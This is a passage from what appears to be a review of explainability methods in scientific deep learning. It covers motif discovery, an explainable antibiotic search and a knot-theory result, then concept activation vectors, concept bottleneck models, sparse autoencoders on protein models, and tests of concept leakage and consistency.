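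The collection includes only motifs supported by test-tube experiments. This requirement keeps out artefacts such as those from Tn5, but it would also exclude any correct motif that no earlier experiment had found, so the collection cannot be used to measure how well the pipeline finds new motifs. Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the motifs by matching them to existing profiles, and they take this as a reason to keep maintaining those profiles by hand.

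In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) measured open DNA and gene activity in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs and trained ChromBPNet models for 189 cell types. They obtained 508 motifs, more than half of which were pairs of sites. They kept the 38 motifs that resembled nothing in existing databases. These could be new biology, traces of the assay or accidents of training.

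Repeated training can help distinguish discoveries from shortcuts before any laboratory experiment. The team trained five networks for each cell type, each time holding out different chromosomes. A motif that only one of the five learned would be a poor candidate for an experiment. A motif that all five learned would be a better candidate, but it could still reflect a fault in the assay, which all five would also learn.

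In the same paper, a reader could easily mistake confirmation of a measurement for confirmation of an explanation. Several stretches of DNA that a database listed as active in the mouse heart were open only in liver cells in the new data. In sectioned embryos, Liu and colleagues found that all six of their leading candidates were active in the liver. For one of these, DeepLIFT also highlighted two motifs of the GATA family, which fits the known role of the protein GATA1 in making red blood cells. The tissue sections confirmed the measurement of open DNA but did not test the two motifs.

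### A substructure that led to an antibiotic

In drug discovery, an explanation can narrow down what to test. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises their team's search for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections in hospitals. The team tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium and their toxicity to three types of human cell. Graph neural networks trained on the results then scored 12,076,365 untested compounds. The team kept the 3,646 that had high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and suitable chemistry.

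To explain the scores, they searched each molecule for a small piece that would score highly by itself. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which removes atoms and bonds step by step, runs the network on what remains, and explores the more promising branches further. Scoring a piece by itself differs from occlusion, which measures how much the prediction drops when a part is missing. The team calls the resulting piece a rationale, and a chemist can draw it, look it up and search for it in other compounds.

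The team computed rationales for 380 compounds. The full paper, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, reports laboratory tests of 283 compounds. The active ones were concentrated in the classes defined by the rationales. Two compounds with the same rationale worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). One of the two reduced MRSA in mouse models of skin infection and deeper thigh infection.

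Tests in mice confirmed that the compound works. It is less clear how much the explanation contributed, because the same networks had already picked out the compounds by their scores. An earlier antibiotic candidate, halicin, was found using a graph network with no explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the change from halicin to the new class a "pivotal maturation" and says that halicin lacked a mechanistic explanation. But the rationale for the new class is not a mechanism either. Laboratory work showed that the new compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, and Wong and Collins describe the networks as agnostic about mechanism.

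The best evidence for the explanation is that active compounds were concentrated in the classes it identified. It gave the team a reason to pursue a family of related molecules instead of a single hit, and chemists need such a family to improve a drug.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematics offers the cleanest outside test, since a proof does not depend on the network. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used attribution to look for a link between two kinds of knot invariant. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, such as the volume of the space around the knot, come from the geometry of that space. Another, the signature σ, is a whole number defined quite differently. The team suspected that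 the two kinds were related but did not know how.

A network trained to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric invariants did far better than chance, so some relation had to exist. The researchers then averaged the size of the gradient for each invariant over many knots. Three invariants stood out: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. All three describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. As a check, the researchers trained another network on these three alone, and it predicted the signature about as well.

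The mathematicians in the team combined the three into one new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = the real part of λ/μ.

The signature was close to half the slope. The first conjecture was that the gap never grows faster than the volume, with c₁ and c₂ as constants:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂.

It held in several large collections of knots, and it was false. The team constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. They then brought in another of the invariants with a fairly high gradient, the injectivity radius inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. With it, they proved that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot (the kind for which these geometric invariants exist),

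|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³.

When the injectivity radius is small, the right-hand side is large, which leaves room for the counterexamples.

The gradient narrowed a list of inputs to three numbers, and people then found the ratio, the counterexamples and the proof. It was this useful because every input was already a concept that knot theorists use. A map over pixels in a drawing of the knot would not have identified any quantities for them to combine.

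### What the confirmed cases have in common

In all these cases, the explanation identified something a person could alter, measure or calculate: a letter on an X-ray, half a second of EEG, two bases, a piece of a molecule, or three invariants. Not all of these are domain concepts; the half second of EEG has no name, although the team soon connected it with the brain's known response to a visual signal. In genomics and chemistry, by contrast, the researchers could do little with the scores until another step turned them into motifs or substructures.

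The successful teams also knew a great deal about their subject before they computed a map. DeGrave and colleagues knew where the images had come from, and Trocellier and colleagues already suspected that the arrow was to blame. Both teams could have run the decisive test without a map. The cases therefore show that maps can be part of a discovery, but rarely that the discovery needed one. Showing that would require a comparison, such as a second group that works from the predictions alone.

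The largest gap in this evidence is unpublished failures. Researchers rarely test explanations in the laboratory, and they have little reason to write up a highlighted motif that turned out to do nothing. The false conjecture about knots was published because a theorem followed it, and the failed attempt to remove electrodes was published because moving the window worked. If a team edited twenty highlighted sites and published only the three that behaved as predicted, its paper would look the same as one from a team that edited three and was right every time.

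## How explanations in terms of domain concepts work

Unlike the knot invariants, most inputs are not themselves concepts, so explaining a network in terms of lesions or motifs requires connecting those concepts to something the network computes. One way is to cluster attribution maps into motifs. Most other methods use the network's activations, the values its inner units take for a given input. These methods differ in who supplies the concepts, which largely determines whether they can find a concept that nobody has named.

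| Method | Who supplies the concepts | Data needed | Can it reveal an unnamed concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | The user | Examples of each concept, and random inputs | No |
| Concept bottleneck model | Specialists | Concept labels for the training data | No, but a loss of accuracy can hint that one is missing |
| Concept relevance propagation | The network; the user names them | Unlabelled inputs to search for examples | Yes, if a single channel represents it |
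| ConEx | A language model | Images of each class | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | The network; people, databases or language models name them | Many unlabelled inputs | Yes |
| Mechanistic bottleneck (M-CBM) | The network; a language model names and labels them | The network's training images | Only one that a language model can describe |

### Concepts as directions

For a given input, a layer with m units produces m activations, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that represents a concept as a direction in this space and measures how the output changes as the activations move in that direction.

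Suppose a network recognises zebras, and a researcher wants to know whether stripes affect its output. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. The network need not have been trained on these pictures, and it does not change during the procedure.

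The researcher next takes images of zebras and calculates how the raw score for "zebra" responds to a small step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the layer's activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the raw score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

For example, take a layer with two units, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and four images.

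| Gradient at the layer | Sensitivity to the concept |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were 0.001. It therefore does not mean that stripes account for three quarters of the prediction. Saturation also affects the score, as it does the gradient. For the gene with two interchangeable binding sites, the sensitivity to every concept, even "binding site", is zero when both sites are intact.

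Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. If both sets are random, swapping them reverses v and turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25, so the scores of meaningless vectors average 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

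A weakness of the test is that every run uses the same concept pictures, so thirty unrelated pictures could give consistent scores because of something they happen to share. A stricter control replaces the concept pictures with sets of random pictures and checks whether the real concept's scores differ from the random sets' scores.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use to assign the grade had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored high, which was consistent with the network's known tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV provides no way to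 do this.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that other researchers have used human concepts in a similar way to interpret networks for breast cancer tissue, heart scans and storm prediction. The framework for Korean rain forecasts uses similar classifiers but no derivative, so its results show that the activations carry information about a stationary front, not that the forecast depends on it.

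### Concepts that the prediction has to pass through

A concept bottleneck model would let the doctor make her correction. It has two stages:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second, f, predicts the target from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues built such models from ordinary networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

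Koh and colleagues' main scientific example is knee arthritis. From an X-ray, the model predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists had rated both the concepts and the grade for 36,369 data points. Koh's team compared three ways to train the two stages.

| Training | What f learns from | Typical error in the grade |
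|---|---|---|
| Independent | The radiologists' concept ratings | 0.435 |
| Sequential | The predictions of g, once g is fully trained | 0.418 |
| Joint | The predictions of g, while both stages are still learning | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 |

Joint training minimises

error in the target + λ × error in the concepts,

so λ sets how closely the units must match their concepts.

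A radiologist corrects a concept by replacing one value of ĉ and running f again. Suppose f is 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, and g predicts 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs. The predicted grade is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. If the radiologist sees that the "spur" is an artefact in the image and sets the value for spurs to 0, the grade falls to 1.2.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the ratings in the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, because f had learned from true ratings. After joint training with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error, because the units no longer represented the concepts they were named after. No radiologist worked with the model, so the experiment shows how much correct concept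 values help but not how often a doctor would supply them.

Correcting a concept value also changes only the model's estimate. Koh and colleagues note that swelling might predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling value to show that a knee is swollen would then rightly raise the predicted arthritis grade, although making the knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

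Collecting concept labels is expensive, but it can reduce the number of examples needed. On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model that has d input features and k concepts, where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. As the training set grows,

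excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ (σ_Y² × k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where excess error is whatever exceeds the unavoidable minimum. With 1,000 features, 10 concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the target, the ratio is at most 0.1. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and specialists can rate them consistently.

The knee task suits this approach unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The approach works less well for identifying bird species. With 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, the sequential model misclassified 24.3% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. A gap like this can suggest that the list of concepts is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing. Joint training reduced the error to 19.9%, but the improvement may come partly from units that carry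 information beyond their labels, a problem called leakage.

### Finding where a concept matters

Neither TCAV nor a bottleneck shows where in an image the concept is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, get both answers by splitting an attribution map into one map per concept. Their method, CRP, is layer-wise relevance propagation with a filter. On the way back through the network, it stops at a chosen layer and passes on only the relevance of the units that represent one concept:

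Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) δⱼ Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 for those units and 0 for the rest of the layer.

The small network that tripped up the alpha-beta rule shows the effect. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, 2x₁) and h₃ = max(0, 3x₂), and its output is h₁ − h₂ + h₃. At (1, 1), CRP splits the z-rule's scores by hidden unit:

| Hidden unit | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +1 | 0 |
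| h₂ | −2 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | +3 |
| Sum | −1 | +3 |

The full map shows only that x₁ lowered the output, while the separate maps show that x₁ raised it by one route and lowered it more by another.

Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel of a convolutional network, the grid of responses from one filter, as a concept. The channels have no names, so the method shows pictures in which a channel was most relevant to a prediction, and the user works out what the pictures have in common. Choosing pictures by relevance rather than activation matters because a channel can respond strongly without supporting the prediction. For example, several channels in one network responded to buttons, but those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop".

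For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map highlighted the head. CRP traced part of this to channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes", but the most relevant channel overall was one for the dots on the bird's body. Similarly, when a map highlights the T wave of a heartbeat, CRP could show a cardiologist whether the wave's height or timing mattered, if the network used a separate channel for each. The team also applied CRP to time series, but most of their demonstrations use photographs.

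However, a channel may not correspond to a single concept. In one network, a channel that responded to thin white strokes helped recognise safes, whistles and mops, because many pictures of these objects carried a watermark. The channel also helped recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing it to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore damage legitimate predictions.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start from names instead. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. ConEx drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's images or cover too little of the object. For each remaining concept, it runs 100 outlined pieces through the network, along with 100 pieces that show other concepts, and computes

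v = average activations for the concept − average activations for the others.

ConEx uses v to make a map M of where the network's activations match the concept in a new image, scaled from 0 to 1. It then multiplies M, point by point, by the relevance of the channels associated with the concept. A beak that the network detects but does not use gets a score near zero, as does a relevant region that is not a beak. To combine the concepts into one map, ConEx weights each concept by the proportional drop in the predicted probability when that concept's region is blanked out. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

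This last step is a form of occlusion, so if a beak and a crest are each enough to identify the bird, both get low weights.

The ConEx maps did slightly better than the best attribution maps on deletion and insertion tests with everyday objects and birds. ConEx can also combine its concepts with relevance scores from other methods, which raised SHAP's insertion score from 47.5 to 57.0. Part of these gains may come from restricting the map to whole, recognisable parts. The method depends on models that can list and outline the relevant parts, which is easier for birds than for tissue samples or ocean currents. Its maps work only for convolutional networks.

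### Letting the network supply the concepts

The channel for white strokes illustrates a wider problem. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in several, an arrangement called superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations a of one layer as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then to recover a from that list:

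h = max(0, W(a − b) + c), â = Vh + b.

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hₖ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or large entries. Papers usually call the entries "features", but calling them "latents" avoids confusion with the features of the input.

Suppose that a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three latents, which stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rewrite the activations (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, or as 2 of the third. Both are exact, but the entries add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the single latent. A lower penalty does not show that the latent corresponds to anything a scientist would recognise.

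In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for biological concepts in ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the sequence. They trained autoencoders on the model's activations for five million proteins, expanding each layer's 320 units into 10,240 latents. They then compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have annotated protein features such as binding sites and structural domains.

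To score a match, they used

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the amino acids activating the latent that have the annotation. Recall normally means the share of annotated amino acids that activate the latent, but this penalises a latent that detects one telling detail of a large domain. One latent responded to just two positions in a type of domain hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect and its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent responded anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. They counted a match as clear if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins.

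| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Clear matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's own units | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Latents | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| Latents from ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The latents had many more chances to match a concept than the units did, and the recall rule is lenient. The shuffled network is the best control for both problems, because it had just as many latents and the same rule applied to them. Hundreds of its latents did match individual amino acids, which shows that an autoencoder can find simple patterns in the data even when the network has learned nothing.

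Swiss-Prot accounts for fewer than 20% of the latents across the layers. To describe others, Simon and Zou had a language model write a description of each latent from the database entries for about 40 proteins and the strength of the latent's response to each. They then had the language model use the description to predict the latent's response to new proteins. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. This is a good check on the descriptions, though the language model was again working from what biologists had already written about these proteins.

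Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One latent responds to a particular position in the Nudix box, a protein motif. It responded strongly to a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has one. A different latent suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound, though this prediction still needs testing. Researchers can act on predictions like these because each one identifies a protein and a place on it to examine.

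Researchers can test whether a latent affects the model's output by changing its value and letting the model continue. Simon and Zou did this with latents that respond to the repeating pattern in collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine. Raising these latents at one glycine also made the model more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Changing latents that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the change was made. The experiment confirms what those latents do in the model, but the collagen pattern is much simpler than most patterns biologists care about.

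Other researchers soon took the same approach. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also found latents with a biological meaning. Simon and Zou had already posted their study in December 2024, although MIT News called the later one the first to use sparse autoencoders on protein language models. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies Simon and Zou's design to a model trained to predict how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some latents matched known influences on stability, while others pointed to amino acids whose role nobody has established.

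The most interesting latents for discovery are those that match no known concept. Existing lists of known concepts are short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs held only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one by experiment takes so much work. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat latents that help to predict a property but match no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. This is appropriate because an unexplained latent could equally reflect a quirk of the training data.

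Even a named latent needs testing on new data. The genome model Evo 2 has a latent for prophages, which are viral genomes lodged in the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this latent on a range of genomes. It responded cleanly to the prophages in some genomes, but was noisy or responded in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the latent averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. That is impressive for something nobody trained to find prophages, but a biologist who assumed the latent always marked prophages would make mistakes in some genomes.

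A missing unit also doesn't prove that a model ignores a concept. The weather model with a unit for atmospheric rivers but none for atmospheric blocking could still represent blocking across several units.

### A bottleneck built from the network's own concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts in advance, and a sparse autoencoder can provide one. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano combine the two in a method called M-CBM. They argue that a list written in advance may include concepts that do not help with the task or that a model cannot learn from the data. For skin lesions, a language model without access to the network suggested "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

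M-CBM starts with a trained image classifier and fits a sparse autoencoder to its activations. The language model GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each latent based on ten images that activate the latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 then labels whether each concept is present in up to about 1,000 images. With these labels, De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer on top of the original network, followed by a linear classifier. They train a new layer instead of using the latents directly as the bottleneck because a latent's name is only a guess, whereas the new layer learns to predict what the name describes.

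A linear classifier that draws on dozens of concepts at once would be no easier to follow than the original network, so the team limits how many concepts matter. A concept's contribution to a class is its predicted value times its weight. The team tunes the classifier until, on average, the five largest contributions make up 95% of the total, ignoring signs.

A test of M-CBM used 73 concepts to classify about 1,500 images of pigmented skin lesions into seven classes. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or $12 in total. With the limit of five, M-CBM classified 72.8% of the images correctly, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier bottleneck under the same limit and 79.4% for the original network. The concepts therefore explain a simpler and less accurate model than the one they came from.

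As with the knee X-rays, a user can correct individual predictions. For one image, M-CBM wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, mostly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. A dermatologist could check the image for such nests, whereas a highlighted patch of skin would not name a feature to check. However, the check is only as reliable as the concept layer, and some leakage remains even with few concepts.

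De Santis and colleagues hope that methods like this will let people learn from networks that match or exceed human experts. They cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. M-CBM can find a concept that no specialist thought to list, but only if GPT-4.1 can put it into words. Some of the names for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting showed GPT-4.1 the skin around the mole. If a latent responds to something that has no name, GPT-4.1 will still supply one, and the new layer will learn whatever that name describes.

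## Experiments that test concept explanations

Like attribution maps, concept explanations can point to something the network does not rely on. They can also mislabel what a unit responds to. A dermatologist who reads "blue-gray ovoid nests" will take it as a finding about the lesion, even if the unit with that label responds to something else. Researchers have therefore begun to test the names as well as the scores.

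### What a concept score passes on

A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Each score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, so it can also carry other information. Suppose a model has to predict severe arthritis from one concept, bone spurs, but severity depends only on whether the joint space has narrowed, a concept the model lacks. Knees may have either feature, both or neither, and these four kinds are equally common.

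| Knee | Spurs | Narrowing | Severe | Model's spur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 0.1 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.7 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

All four spur scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. Spurs don't help predict severity, because half the knees with spurs and half the knees without them are severe. Yet the second stage can learn to predict "severe" for scores between 0.2 and 0.5 and for scores above 0.8, and it will be right every time. If a radiologist then replaces the scores with exact 0s and 1s, the model classifies knee B as not severe and knee C as severe, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

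This extra information is leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H measures uncertainty in bits, y is the target, c the yes/no concepts and ĉ the scores. For someone who knows only whether each knee has spurs, severity is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit, the entire answer.

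*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage from concepts unrelated to the task. The model's first stage scored images of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second stage used the scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answer for both concepts was always no, and the second stage should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, although the team had trained the first stage without using whether digits were odd or even. A score depends on how far an image lies from the model's boundary for the concept, so it varies with the digit's shape even when the answer is always no.

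Meaningless concepts also leak information. In another test, the team drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and counted every image on one side of a boundary as a "yes". The table gives the accuracy on odd and even digits.

| Number of random concepts | From yes/no values | From the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. Rounding the scores would remove part of the problem, but a hundred random yes/no answers still describe an image fairly well. High accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

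Leakage gets worse when the concept list lacks a concept the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and set the label to "yes" when at least two were positive. A jointly trained model with concepts for only two of the quantities reached an AUROC of 0.999, though the true values of those two concepts allow at most 0.875. Each of the two concept scores also encoded information about the third quantity. When the team added an extra, unlabelled unit for the missing concept, the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

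In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-ray models that Koh and colleagues introduced. They trained each model with just one of the ten concepts and compared its predictions with those made from the radiologists' own rating of that concept.

| How the grade was predicted | Typical error, one concept | Typical error, all ten |
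|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' ratings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models hardly needed the other nine concepts, because the unit for any single concept could pass on most of what the X-ray revealed about the grade. For nearly every concept, sequential models also predicted the grade slightly better than the ratings did. That could be leakage, but a score halfway between two ratings may also reflect the size of a spur, which is legitimate information about the concept.

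Margeloiu and colleagues recommend independent training, because the second stage is then never trained on the hidden signal. In the example of the four knees, it would learn that spurs do not predict severity. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) proposes keeping the scores but computing them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with different units switched off at random. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) detects leakage in a finished model by comparing two simple classifiers that predict the label from the least relevant concepts. One classifier uses the true concept values and the other uses the model's scores. If the second does better, information has leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that such a gap can prompt specialists to look for a missing concept.

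### Leakage that survives correction

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in science. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign. The model has to store the extra information separately from the concept's value, so that correcting the value leaves that information intact. In the example of the four knees, a separate unnamed unit could pass on the narrowing, and correcting the spur score would then do no harm.

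To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for any error the model makes when every labelled concept is set to its true value. The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of their 112 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts raised the larger model's accuracy only when it had been trained with the penalty.

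Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to identify a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as two independently trained models shared. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leaky models can't respond properly to correction. They are less persuasive about explanation, because 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones, and the extra accuracy had to come largely from unnamed units. A clinician who wants good predictions and the ability to correct them may accept unnamed units, but for a scientist those units might contain the discovery or a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks.

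### Different examples, different explanations

Methods that explain an existing network also depend on someone's labelled examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the explanations depend on those examples by explaining one scene-recognition network with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. In the simplest method, a linear model predicted the network's output from the objects labelled in each photograph, and the objects with the largest weights served as the explanation.

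| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

They also labelled 123 of the network's units with the concept that activated each one most clearly. Sixty units got very different labels from the two datasets. For example, one unit was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

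Some of this disagreement may come from differences in which concepts were labelled, since a method cannot use an unlabelled concept. Concept activation vectors allow a stricter comparison because the team computed them for the same 32 concepts in both sets. The vectors separated pictures with and without the concept reasonably well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The study did not compare the TCAV scores computed from these vectors, which might differ less, but two nearly perpendicular vectors can give sensitivities with opposite signs. TCAV's usual significance test would not detect this problem because it keeps the concept pictures fixed.

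Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using examples that resemble the network's training data. A dermatologist could also define "irregular border" twice, using pictures from a different hospital each time, and report only the conclusions that hold for both definitions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain, so the network may not have used them. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers, for example, suggests that the network detects those objects and infers the room from them. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations, then compared the classifiers' accuracy with the scene network's accuracy on its own classes. On a measure that adjusts for how rare each item is, bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9%, showers 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%. The median was 7.6%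 for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is a sensible warning but too strict as a rule. The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them while each concept got only a linear classifier. Several weak clues can also together support a confident answer. A network that often misses toilets, showers and bathtubs could still recognise a bathroom from whichever of them it detects.

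### Vectors that change between layers and mix concepts

A researcher who computes a concept vector must also choose a layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call vectors in two layers consistent if adding the first vector to the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer. This condition easily fails in ordinary networks. Suppose the later layer is a single ReLU, max(0, a), and the concept vector in the earlier layer adds 1 to a. The later activation rises from 2 to 3 if a is 2, but stays at 0 if a is −3. No single vector in the later layer can match both effects.

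A concept may therefore raise the output when tested in one layer and have no effect in another, and both results can be correct for their layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Nicolson's work and a study by Piratla and colleagues as evidence that concept scores can give inconsistent explanations. Piratla and colleagues found high variance in concept explanations and recommended reporting the uncertainty.

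Concept vectors can also be entangled, which means that a vector named after one concept partly represents another. Suppose one unit responds to a lesion's irregular border and another to its dark colour, and most of the example lesions with irregular borders are also dark. The classifier that defines the "irregular border" vector can use both differences, and it might arrive at v = (0.8, 0.6). If the network's output depends only on darkness, its gradient at this layer is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "irregular border" is

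0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

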